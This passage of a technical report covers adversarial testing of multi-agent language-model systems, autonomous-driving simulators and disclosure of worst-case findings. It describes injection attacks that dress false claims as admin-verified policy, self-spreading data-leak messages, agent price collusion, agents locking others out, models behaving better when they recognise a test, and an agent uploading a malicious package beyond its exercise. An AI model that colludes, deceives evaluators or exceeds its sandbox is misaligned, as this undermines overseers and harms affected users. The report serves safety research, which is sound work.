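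The trained model reached a combined score of 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 before training, 0.60 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.38 for GPT 5.4. It had trained on the two kinds of market that the score covers, and the other models hadn't, so its lead doesn't show that it would perform better on a new problem. It had also trained only against opponents that never adapted.

The score also doesn't penalise high prices. It rewards stable prices, surviving firms and profits, and its "welfare" component measures only how well the market survives. During training, prices settled near $2, twice the unit cost. A cartel that kept every firm in business could score well, so a tester who used this score to look for harm would miss the kind of pricing that Tian studied.

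### Larger groups and newer models

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, attacked a larger market. Eighteen agents, all running DeepSeek-V3, each produce one of three goods and have to trade for the other two. A trader can cheat by taking the other side's goods and delivering nothing. If both sides hand a trade to a neutral mediator, neither can cheat. Over 200 rounds, Ng and Shen added up to 16 attackers, who made up almost half of the market by the end.

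When the attackers cheated on every trade, each honest trader's total gain averaged 1,556. Ng and Shen then replaced these attackers with language models and rewrote their prompt five times, each time in response to how the previous version had failed. They did this search by hand and ran each version once. The first version backfired, raising the honest traders' gain by 14%, while the sixth reduced it by 13.3%.

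The sixth version cited real trades but added uncheckable claims about the other trader's motives, and it flooded honest traders with tempting offers. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell by 28.5%, from 1,912 to 1,367. The market never collapsed, because honest traders who still trusted each other could use the mediator.

A 13% loss is hard to interpret without repeated runs, since the first version changed the result by as much in the opposite direction. Ng and Shen call the mediated market robust, and they define robustness by comparison with an unmediated market under the same attack. They didn't make this comparison for the optimised attackers, which they used only on the mediated market. An automated search through a few hundred variants might also find a much stronger attack than a test of six handwritten ones.

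Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments with several generations of its Claude models, though none of the experiments used a search. In a pricing game with three to eight sellers, agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without a direct channel still colluded, using a public list of offers to match each other's prices to the penny.

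Newer models did better in some of the other tests. In one, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which lied. As that source lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while the newer Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. In another, three agents received incompatible instructions for the same software. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent forcing the others out or with no settlement, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. However, Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out before they agreed to a truce, so the conflict could still do damage.

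The liar in the route test followed a fixed script. In Wang and colleagues' games, the attackers were optimised against their targets. An opponent optimised against Mythos 5 in this way could choose when to lie and might deceive the model much more often.

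## Scaling the search to many adapting agents

A prompt search against one language-model agent is cheap. Suppose it runs for 10 rounds, tries 20 candidate attacks per round and plays 20 episodes with each candidate. That makes 4,000 episodes, or $400 at 10 cents an episode. But some failures depend on which agents meet, and 50 types of agent form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. Repeating the search for every combination gives:

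| Target | Searches | Episodes | Cost at 10 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed agent | 1 | 4,000 | $400 |
| Every pair among 50 types | 1,225 | 4.9 million | $490,000 |
| Every triple | 19,600 | 78.4 million | $7.84 million |
| Every group of four | 230,300 | 921 million | $92 million |

A real search would probably take more computation than this, because episodes with more agents take longer to run, and three agents can communicate in a chain or all with each other, which adds arrangements to test. Developers also keep changing the agents. If they replace one of the 50 types, the tester has to redo 49 pairs and 1,176 triples, which takes another 4.9 million episodes.

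### What a result means when the target changes

A scripted seller that always charges 10% above cost is a fixed target. An attack that works on it in 14 of 20 episodes should work about as often next month, and the tester can replay the same episodes after a repair.

Language-model agents usually adapt within an episode. Their weights stay the same, but the conversation so far affects each reply, so an agent that has caught one lie may doubt the next message. A fixed list of messages can therefore be a weak attack, and the search should look for a rule that chooses each message in response to the last reply. The tester can still repeat the result if the agent's memory can be reset between episodes, but that isn't always possible. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents had built up reputations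 and weeks of conversations. On such a platform, each attack adds to the agents' history, so the next attack starts under different conditions.

If developers retrain the agents between episodes, the search no longer has a single target. Scores from round 1 and round 10 come from different agents, so a surrogate model fitted to both can make wrong predictions. Each finding shows only that a particular version failed against a particular attack. To get results that stay useful after retraining, the tester has to treat the retraining process as the system under test and measure how much computation it takes to make each new version fail.

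Failures can become much less common from one model to the next. In one of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also held private facts that pointed to the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. Failures can also get worse, because more capable models can act more quickly and forcefully against other agents.

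*Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) criticizes red teams, who attack a system to test it, for often not repeating their attacks on later versions. Replaying 100 stored attacks for 20 episodes each takes 2,000 episodes, half as many as one new search, but it can only show whether the old attacks still work.

### Why attack and defence can go in circles

Suppose an attacker can send agents either forged orders from an administrator or invented deadlines. The agents can learn to check one or the other, but if they check both, they refuse too many honest requests. An unchecked attack causes a loss of 10.

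The attacker starts with forged orders, so developers train the agents to check orders, and the loss falls from 10 to 0. A new search finds that invented deadlines work. After retraining, the agents check deadlines but no longer orders, so forged orders work again. The loss alternates between 10 and 0 indefinitely, and the reported result depends on whether the tester stops after an attack or after retraining.

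Each side is making its best response to the other's last move, but no pair of fixed choices satisfies both. The only equilibrium is for both sides to mix their two options equally, which gives an average loss of 5. Smaller training steps don't necessarily lead there. Let x run from −1 (always deadlines) to 1 (always orders) for the attacker, and let y do the same for the agents' checks. The average loss is 5(1 − xy). If both sides adjust at once, each in the direction that helps it, one step of size η gives

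x′ = x − ηy

y′ = y + ηx

and the squared distance from the balanced point, x² + y², grows by a factor of 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 139 steps until one side reaches its limit.

Training each side against all of the other's past strategies, weighted equally, can help, and is one of the options in PSRO. For two opponents with strictly opposed interests, the average behaviour then approaches the balanced mix, but this can fail with three or more agents or when interests partly overlap, as in most markets. The cycle ends completely if the agents can learn both checks without refusing honest requests, so a tester should find out whether a repair has brought back an old weakness.

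### Ways to shrink the search

The estimates in the table assume that all 50 types differ in ways that matter. If they are five models with ten prompts each, and the prompts make little difference, only 15 pairs and 35 triples remain, including those that use the same model more than once. Searching the pairs then takes 60,000 episodes, and searching the triples takes 140,000. Player reduction relies on a similar assumption, which is riskier for language models because they are so sensitive to their prompts.

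Sparse networks also reduce the number of groups to search. If each type exchanges messages with only four others, there are 100 interacting pairs, which take 400,000 episodes, and at most 300 connected triples, which take up to 1.2 million. The main objection to searching only small groups is that an error can travel through a long chain of agents, none of which fails badly alone or in a pair.

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by measuring agents individually and combining the results. Its method, REPA, runs a workflow with and without a planted error. Another language model scores how much each agent's input and output changed, and REPA uses these scores to estimate how much of the error each agent passes on. If three agents in a chain pass on 80%, 50% and 90%, the final output contains 36% of the original error. The full method tracks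 four kinds of error and follows every path through the workflow. Component contracts combine local guarantees in a similar way, but REPA needs no guarantees.

On three Qwen models, REPA's ranking of set-ups by how strongly they responded to errors had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for the best method that ignored the individual agents. REPA was only slightly better at predicting the size of the response, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. It can therefore help decide which workflows to search first, but not establish that one is safe. The estimates became fairly stable after about 100 measurements per agent, so the number of measurements needed grows with the number of agents, not the number of combinations. The planted errors weren't optimised as attacks, and agents might pass on optimised attacks more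 readily.

The search can also vary something that all agents share, which leaves far fewer options to test. If 50 agents each choose among ten actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10^1000 possible plans. A trading rule that they all follow, with four settings and ten possible values for each, has only 10,000 versions, and a false news item that they all read is a single input. Shared inputs can also do more damage. When Yu and colleagues gave the same factual error to every agent that read the task, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, compared with about 2 to 4 points when they gave it to one agent. A search limited to shared inputs would miss attacks that tell different agents different things.

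### How errors spread through a network

A mean-field approximation replaces the individual interactions with averages. In Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, β is the chance that an agent adopts a false claim from one neighbour in one round, and δ is the chance that it later drops the claim. A new error grows at first if

βρ(A) > δ

where ρ(A), the spectral radius of the network, equals the number of links per agent when every agent has the same number. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, an error fades if each agent has two links and grows by about 10% a round if each has four. A star with one hub and 16 other agents also has a spectral radius of 4, although its agents have fewer than two links on average. A tester can use such formulas to compare thousands of network shapes without running any agents.

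Measurements also show that the shape of the network affects how far an error spreads. Xie and colleagues tested six popular frameworks for building groups of agents by planting an outdated notice in the first agent's instructions. In five of the frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice. In star networks, an error planted in the hub always reached all the agents, but an error planted in an outer agent had an infection rate of only 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in another.

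The formula treats β as a constant, but an attacker can search for wording that raises it. When Xie and colleagues inserted a bare false claim into ordinary messages, it rarely corrupted the final result. Presented as company policy or as verified by an administrator, the claim succeeded in 85% to 100% of tasks in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in the sixth. A network that looks safe when tested with accidental errors may therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker who optimises the wording.

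The threshold is also less sharp in a small network than in the formula. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, simulated 32 agents and counted an outbreak whenever at least seven of them repeated a false claim. The growth factor below is the average number of others that one misled agent misleads at the start:

| Share of exposures that mislead | Links per agent | Growth factor | Chance of an outbreak |
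|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 16 | 0.64 | 4.6% |
| 1/3 | 30 | 1.20 | 19.6% |
| 2/3 | 16 | 1.28 | 26.6% |
| 2/3 | 30 | 2.40 | 58.4% |

Removing links slows the spread but gives agents fewer opinions to compare. If each agent is right 65% of the time and errors are independent, an agent needs 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. In the third row of the table, 16 links give a growth factor above 1, so no network could reach that accuracy and stay below the threshold.

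Niu and colleagues also tested six agents running Grok 4.3. The average number of neighbours misled by one false report rose from 0.667 with two links per agent to 1.333 with four and 1.667 with five. These numbers are weak evidence of Grok's gullibility, because the researchers displayed a reliability figure for every source and the model followed the higher figure in all 420 decisions. Two of the six agents had a private source less reliable than the false report, so a third of the exposed neighbours adopted it in every network.

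Extra links can help when messages go missing or arrive damaged. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, introduced such faults in 15,882 runs. Agents completed 53.0% of tasks when the final agent had a second route to the evidence, but only 3.3% in a chain and 3.2% in a hierarchy. The second route carried an undamaged copy, so an attacker who could reach both routes would remove the advantage. A fifth of the failures gave no immediate warning, and the share rose to 76% when messages arrived with parts missing. A search that scores runs by error signals would miss many of these failures, so it should check the finished task.

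### Agents that share a model

Agents running the same model often make the same choices. In an Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently named a code branch "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents sharing a limited system all flooded it with requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

A search can be much easier when agents react alike. Suppose an attack fools a given agent one time in ten. If 20 agents react independently, the chance that it fools all of them is 10⁻²⁰, which is too rare for any search to find. If they all react alike, the chance is one in ten, and testing a single copy would reveal the problem. Most real groups fall between these extremes because their agents have different instructions and histories. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that misaligned behaviour that arises during a task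 might also be correlated across copies of a model.

It's less clear how well failures transfer between different models. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, replacing the model rescued 0.2% to 4.5% of failed runs, while adding the second route rescued 19.3% to 27.0%. This is weak evidence about attacks, since many of the runs failed because the model was missing evidence that a better model wouldn't have received either.

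Deliberate attacks seem to transfer less reliably. Microsoft reports that prompt injection worked on GPT-4o and some small models in a simulated marketplace, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. On the platform with more than 100 agents, even GPT-5 struggled against malicious messages. The models and attacks differed between the two tests, so the comparison can't show whether the larger network caused the difference. OpenAI's GPT-Red likewise found attacks that worked on some models but not others. A tester can use one cheap model to find candidate attacks, but has to confirm them on each model in the group.

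### AI systems that run the search

AI systems can do much of the work of designing attacks. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which leading models solved up to 61% of 70 attack challenges and were more than 5,000 times as efficient as human operators on difficult ones. Current models are considerably stronger. But faster attack design doesn't reduce the 78 million episodes unless the AI also chooses better candidates. One language model did this and needed 9 runs instead of 111 to find a violation of a rule for five simulated cars.

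Groups of agents can also divide the search among themselves. Anthropic gave 45 agents running Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to find flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's flaws were outside the core code that the separate agents were assigned to search. Within the core code, both methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so a tester would gain from using both. Software doesn't change in response to being searched, though, so the result may not carry over to targets that adapt.

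### The largest populations tested

*Agent Smith* (Gu et al., 2024) seems to be the published attack on the largest population of language-model agents, one million. It used a single image to spread a jailbreak (an input that makes a model break its safety rules) among agents that met in random pairs. The attacker had to find only that image, so this is an extreme case of searching over a shared input.

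Tests in which the attacker has to deal with agents that negotiate, trade or form reputations are much smaller:

| Test | Language-model agents | How the attack was chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' bargaining games | 2 | Automated search, up to about 60 prompts |
| Ng and Shen's market with a mediator | Up to 34, including 16 attackers | Six prompts, revised by hand |
| Microsoft Research's platform | More than 100 | Separate attacks, no automated search reported |
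| *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* | Up to 800 | No search, plain simulation |

Even on the Microsoft platform, individual attacks involved only part of the population. A message instructing each agent to reveal private data and pass the instructions on spread through all six agents in a test group. A false accusation drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Many studies of accidental errors are even smaller, and *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) takes its baseline from chains of two and three agents.

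A larger search may exist, because many papers don't report the number of agents. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined 44 security evaluations of multi-agent systems and found that only 18 gave an exact number. In 42 of the 44, no agent could join or leave during a run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that multi-agent failures often emerge unexpectedly and are hard to demonstrate in the laboratory.

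Small tests are especially misleading if a failure appears only above a certain size. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) warns that a group of 16 agents might be unable to copy itself and grow, while a larger group could, because its members can collaborate more. Niu and colleagues' growth factor gives a simpler example. Suppose every agent can message every other, and a misled agent misleads each of the others with a probability of 0.04. The growth factor, the average number of others it misleads, is 0.6 in a group of 16, where errors usually die out, but 1.04 in a group of 27, where they can spread. If each agent instead divides a fixed number of messages among its neighbours, the average doesn't grow with the group, and the test with 16 agents is a much better guide to what happens in larger groups.

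## Judging whether a found failure is plausible

A search can return thousands of failing runs, and engineers must then decide which of them could happen outside the simulator. Several partial tests can help, but each can reject a real danger or accept a failure that occurs only in the simulator.

### How simulator errors attract a search

An optimiser looks for the lowest robustness score, and a simulator error can lower the score just as a real weakness can. Suppose a car always clears the pedestrian by 5 metres, but the simulator measures the gap with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1.5 metres. About one in 2,300 randomly drawn scenarios then shows a false collision. A search that tries 10,000 scenarios and returns the worst one has a 99% chance of returning a false collision. If the errors cluster, a guided search does even worse, because it keeps sampling near the first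 error it finds.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) measured how often found failures depend on the simulator. The study tested three lane-keeping programs in three simulators and called a failure valid if it recurred in all of them. On average, 47% of the failures found by searching in only one simulator were valid. On one road, the same program left its lane in two simulators but not in the third. Possible causes of such differences include simulator bugs and timing problems between the simulator and the driving program. An earlier search tool, *DriveFuzz* (2022), found 33 new bugs, some in the driving software and some in the simulator.

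### Distance from ordinary behaviour

One way to judge plausibility is to estimate how probable the scenario is under a model of normal behaviour. Adaptive stress testing includes this probability in its reward, and bank stress tests exclude scenarios that are too improbable, as measured by Mahalanobis distance or relative entropy. In driving, the model is often a neural network trained on recorded traffic.

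The test filters out very unlikely behaviour, but errors in the model make the test wrong too. Limiting how unlikely each step can be also does little to limit how unlikely the whole run can be. If another car makes ten moves in a row that are each one-tenth as likely as the most likely move, the run is ten billion times less likely than if the car had made the most likely move each time.

Researchers also compare the whole set of generated scenarios with recorded ones. A common measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let P be the distribution of recorded speeds, Q the distribution of generated speeds and M the average of the two. Then

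JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

where D is relative entropy. With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Suppose that 10% of recorded drivers exceed the speed limit. If 50% of generated drivers do, the divergence is 0.147, and if 90% do, it is 0.531.

The measure usually covers one quantity at a time and ignores the order of events. A generated car could drive at ordinary speeds on the wrong side of the road and still score zero. The score also depends on how researchers group the speeds, so scores from different studies aren't comparable.

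### Physical limits

A tester can check whether a scenario is physically possible without knowing how often anything like it occurs. Cars can't slide sideways at will or pass through each other. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation*, enforced such limits while a diffusion model generated traffic scenes. With these limits, the share of physically and behaviourally valid scenes rose from 32.35% to 72.27%.

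Some of these constraints concern behaviour, such as staying on the road and not colliding. They suit ordinary traffic, but a real crash breaks at least one of them. A scenario can also satisfy every physical limit and still be implausible, for example if a driver swerves into traffic for no reason.

### Could a competent driver have avoided it?

Engineers learn little about a driving program from a crash that no driver could have avoided. At 40 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 7.7 metres to stop, so if a pedestrian steps out 6 metres ahead, braking can't prevent the collision. But if the program had already slowed to 30 km/h near the kerb, the car would have needed only 4.3 metres and stopped in time. Whether the crash counts as avoidable therefore depends on how early in the scenario the tester starts judging the program's driving.

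*Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) starts every test from conditions in which a safe response exists. The tests still exposed accidents, software failures and traffic violations in open-source driving programs.

Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR*, combine avoidability with a limit on likelihood. Their program controls one car near the tested car and chooses its moves twice a second:

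1. A network trained on recorded traffic ranks 3,969 possible moves, each a combination of acceleration and turning rate. The program keeps the 20 likeliest.
2. A second network estimates whether the tested car could still avoid a collision after each of these moves.
3. Among the moves that leave an escape, the program picks the one that brings the two cars closest together. If no move leaves an escape, it picks the one that comes nearest to restoring one.

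The second network approximates

V(s) = min over driving policies of ( max over time of h )

where h is negative while the cars are apart and positive once the gap falls below a small threshold. If V is zero or less, a perfect driver starting from state s could keep the cars apart throughout.

The researchers tested the method on 1,000 recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They measured the collision rate in a first run, where the tested car followed its recorded path and couldn't react. In a second run, a planner that could react drove the car, and they measured how often it avoided a crash. They compared the method with others, including ADV-BMT, which generates scenarios in reverse, and FREA, which also aims for avoidable situations.

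| Method | Collisions on the fixed path | Avoided by the planner | Velocity divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% | 0.251 |
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% | 0.213 |
| SaFeR, 20 likeliest moves | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 |
| SaFeR without the avoidability limit | 82.7% | 52.7% | 0.187 |
| SaFeR, 10 likeliest moves | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.153 |
| SaFeR, 50 likeliest moves | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.495 |

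ADV-BMT caused the most collisions, but the planner could avoid few of them. SaFeR's avoidability limit lowered the collision rate by 6.6 percentage points and made far more of the scenarios solvable. Letting the search choose from 50 moves instead of 20 raised the collision rate by only 3.3 points but tripled the velocity divergence. With 10 moves, the search found few collisions, so the method depends on choosing this number well.

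The planner's success rate is an imperfect measure of whether a crash was avoidable. In the 13.5% of SaFeR's scenarios that the planner failed, the crash may have been unavoidable, or the search may have found a real weakness in the planner. Telling these two cases apart requires a better driver than the one under test. Cui and colleagues also used the same planner to generate some of the training data for their avoidability network, which may have favoured SaFeR in the comparison.

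### What real crashes look like

Realism metrics use ordinary driving as the standard, but drivers in real crashes often behave differently. Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RCG*, selected 144 crash scenes from about 1,000 surveillance videos and traced the paths of 385 vehicles and other road users. Leaving the road was common, so the researchers dropped the off-road penalty used in an earlier realism measure. They also labelled 117 manoeuvres as unsafe, and in 83 the road user failed to react. A search that rewards aggressive driving could easily miss such crashes.

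The researchers then modified two scenario generators, CAT and SEAL, to favour behaviour that resembles real unsafe driving, including these crashes. They trained simulated drivers on the resulting scenarios and compared these drivers with others trained on scenarios from a third generator, GOOSE. Lower figures in the first column below mean more extreme scenarios. The last column shows how far the generated accelerations differ from recorded ones.

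| Generator | Drivers' success in its scenarios | Average success after training on them | Acceleration distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOOSE | 42.1% | 31.2% | 0.617 |
| CAT | 32.1% | 36.8% | 0.291 |
| CAT with crash data | 39.2% | 40.4% | 0.281 |
| SEAL | 33.2% | 39.8% | 0.160 |
| SEAL with crash data | 39.1% | 42.8% | 0.117 |

The most extreme scenarios, from the original CAT and SEAL, did not produce the best drivers. GOOSE's scenarios were the mildest and produced the worst drivers, so mildness alone doesn't explain the result. The acceleration distance predicts the ranking of the drivers almost perfectly, so even a crude realism metric may be informative, though only five generators were compared. A similar metric for changes of direction was useless because it barely distinguished unmodified recordings (0.134) from generated scenes (0.135 to 0.138).

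These results show which scenarios make good training material, but those may not be the scenarios most likely to occur. The crash collection also excludes unavoidable collisions and videos that Stoler and colleagues' software couldn't read well.

### Motives and expert review

For attackers and traders, a tester can ask whether anyone would have a reason to act as the scenario requires. The simulated trader who caused the deepest crash lost money, so a real trader would need an outside motive, such as a bet on the fall, which the tester may not know about. For equilibria, the tester can apply the same test by measuring regret, which is how much an agent could gain by switching strategies. The test works badly for accidents, because the 83 road users who failed to react had nothing to gain by not reacting.

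Experts can weigh likelihood, physics and motive together. Lee and colleagues reviewed near collisions between aircraft and found that some depended on an unrealistic pilot model. But review is slow. Sorokin and colleagues' experiments produced more than 6,000 failures, which would take over 200 hours to read at two minutes each. Experts can also share a mistaken belief. The designers of the Moerdijk plant would probably have dismissed a simulated explosion as an error, because they believed the reaction behind it was impossible.

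### Repetition in another simulator

Repeating a failure outside the simulator that produced it is the most direct check for simulator errors. Sorokin and colleagues ran every scenario in two simulators during the search and favoured scenarios that failed in both. The share of valid failures rose from 47% to 70%. Searching separately in each simulator and exchanging the results afterwards gave 65%. The best pair of simulators depended on which lane-keeping program was being tested. One pair reached 99% and 98% for two of the programs but 25% for the third.

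Two simulators can show the same false failure if they share an error. A failure that doesn't recur in the second simulator may still be real if that simulator is wrong. A more accurate simulator therefore helps only if somebody has checked it against measurements. Song, Ye and colleagues note in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) that EU rules for approving automated vehicles require manufacturers to validate their simulation tools.

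### Events without a precedent

Likelihood models and realism metrics rely on past data, but some events may matter precisely because they have never happened. A traffic model trained on recordings without a pile-up will probably give any pile-up a very low probability, and a tester who insists on likely scenarios will discard it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning from Risk* that generators trained on recorded traffic mostly reproduce common patterns, while random or adversarial changes made for variety often damage physical realism.

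A tester can reduce this circularity by judging each step of a scenario separately. A combination may be new even though every step has a precedent, a known physical cause or a motive. Any step with none of these is an assumption to investigate. At Moerdijk, that step was the reaction with the catalyst, which a laboratory test could have confirmed.

Testers can also check a plausibility limit by leaving a known disaster out of the data used to set it. For example, if a limit calibrated on earlier years would have rejected the 2008 financial crisis, it is too strict. This check can show that a limit is too strict for one past event, but it can't show where to set the limit for the next one.

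### Missing reference data for AI agents

Researchers who study driving can compare their scenarios with large public datasets. No comparable record of normal behaviour exists for AI agents that trade or negotiate with each other, so a tester can't calculate how unusual a message or an offer is.

Tests of agents that serve people often use a language model to play the user. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that these simulated users ask more questions and are more polite than real people, and that they are especially poor substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English. On retail tasks, agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user, according to the summary in *Measurement Without Validity* (2026). The simulations made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

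Even if the simulated user behaves realistically, the scoring may be wrong. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes that automatic scores can differ from people's judgements of whether a task succeeded, for instance when the agent solves it in a valid way that the scoring rules don't include. A search could exploit either unrealistic behaviour or incorrect scoring. Simulated sellers and attackers raise the same doubts, and testers probably have even less human behaviour to compare them with.

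### Agents that recognise a test

A language-model agent may behave differently if it thinks it is being tested, whereas a car's brakes work the same way in a test as on the road. Suppose an agent causes harm in 10% of real cases but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate of harm is only 2%. The measured rate can also be too high, because an agent may act more recklessly if it thinks nothing real is at stake.

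When asked, models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use, so guessing gives 0.5. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, and models released since may do better.

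These scores probably overstate what models notice without being asked. The examples of real use came from public sources, which are unlikely to match any company's traffic. Writing style also affected the results, since all the models tested for this effect rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use.

It's less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence on both sides. In one study, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another, on open-weight reasoning models, the effect on answers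 was small at most.

Many models rarely mention being tested. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in less than 5% of their written reasoning under every condition. But a model may notice a test without mentioning it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, which may explain some of the mixed results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment for one frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

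Agents can also mistake reality for a test. In a cybersecurity exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. The model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later showed individual outputs from the run to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% as evidence of real systems. During the run, the model had clearly noted this for only about 1% of them.

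Anthropic also replayed one decision with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model's output mentioned that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the model went outside the exercise about as often as before. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using the original upload route. A tester therefore shouldn't dismiss a failure just because the agent treated its environment as a simulation, since the same mistake can happen in real use.

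Adding realistic detail may not stop a model from recognizing that it is being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that recognition depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario looked. Adversarial searches are especially prone to this problem because they tend to produce strange tasks. Testers can replay each failure with a more ordinary task, and with different hints about whether the scenario is real, to see whether the failure persists.

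### Grading plausibility beside severity

If a report combines plausibility and severity into one number, a likely nuisance can get the same score as a doubtful catastrophe. The two call for different responses, so it's better to report them separately. Severity can stay in its own units, such as megawatts or dollars, while plausibility gets a grade based on the evidence:

| Grade | Evidence | Example | Severity |
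|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | It happened outside the simulation | The trained attacker GPT-Red gets an AI agent that runs a real vending machine to offer goods too cheaply | An item worth over $100 offered for $0.50 |
| Supported | It recurs in independent simulators, and every step has a precedent, a physical cause or a motive | A lane-keeping program fails on an ordinary bend in three simulators | The car leaves its lane |
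| Possible | It breaks no known physical limit, but one step is unprecedented or only one simulator shows it | A car cuts in and causes a crash that another planner avoids | A collision |
| Unconfirmed | It depends on an assumption that nobody has checked | A trader sells 120,000 shares in one second | A $100 share falls by at least $48 |
| Rejected | It breaks a physical limit, or the cause is a known simulator error | A car passes through a barrier and hits a pedestrian | None established |

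A severe finding should stay on the list even if its plausibility grade is low. If an unconfirmed failure could black out a city, the next step is to pay for the measurement or better simulation that would show whether it can happen. A confirmed failure that costs $100 can be repaired without further investigation.

The grade should also come with reasons, because the importance of each plausibility test varies by case. An attacker can cause a scenario on purpose, so for attacks, cost and motive matter more than how often the scenario has occurred. For AI agents, the report should also include whether the agent mentioned being tested and whether the failure persisted when the hints of a test changed.

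## Publishing worst-case findings

A list of a grid's worst outages can help a utility decide which lines to reinforce, but it can also help an attacker decide which to cut. If researchers keep the list secret, attackers have to find the weak lines themselves, but the utility may feel little pressure to reinforce them.

Whether publication raises or lowers the chance of an attack depends mostly on how long repair takes. Suppose a secret weakness takes 24 months to repair, and each month there is a 1% chance that an attacker exploits it. The chance of an attack before the repair is 1 − 0.99^24, or 21%. Suppose publication raises the monthly chance to 5% but also speeds up the repair. If the repair takes six months, the chance of an attack is 26%, and if it takes four, 19%. The break-even point is about 4.7 months, so publication has to shorten the repair by roughly the same factor as it raises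 the monthly risk.

The usual arguments for openness are stronger in some cases than in others. Outsiders can check a published result only if they have the data and skill to repeat the analysis. Publicity can push an owner to act, which helps if the owner has been putting off a repair it could make. Attackers may find the weakness even if it isn't published. This is likely when the search takes few resources and uses public data, and much less likely when it needs the owner's records.

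The main argument for restricting publication is that publishing saves attackers work and can't be undone. The saved work matters most if the search is the hard part of an attack, and less if the hard part is reaching and destroying the equipment. Secrecy also allows time for slow repairs, but this helps only if the owner knows about the weakness and uses the time.

### What to release

Researchers don't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing:

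| Release | Benefit | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The method | Others can check and improve it | Low if attackers lack the data or skill to run it |
| Working code | Others can reproduce the results and find bugs | Saves attackers the programming |
| Results on a public test network | Researchers can compare methods on the same problem | Low, though they show which kinds of attack do most damage |
| Results on a real system, without locations | Regulators and the public learn how serious the problem is | Attackers learn that an attack could work |
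| The exact scenario | The owner can replay the failure and repair it | Attackers can copy it |

Different levels can go to different audiences. A grid researcher might publish the first three, give the fourth to a regulator and give the fifth only to the owner. How dangerous the last level is to release also depends on the system. Anyone who can message an AI agent can try a published attack prompt within minutes, but an attacker with a list of substations still has to reach them.

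### A misleading model of the US grid

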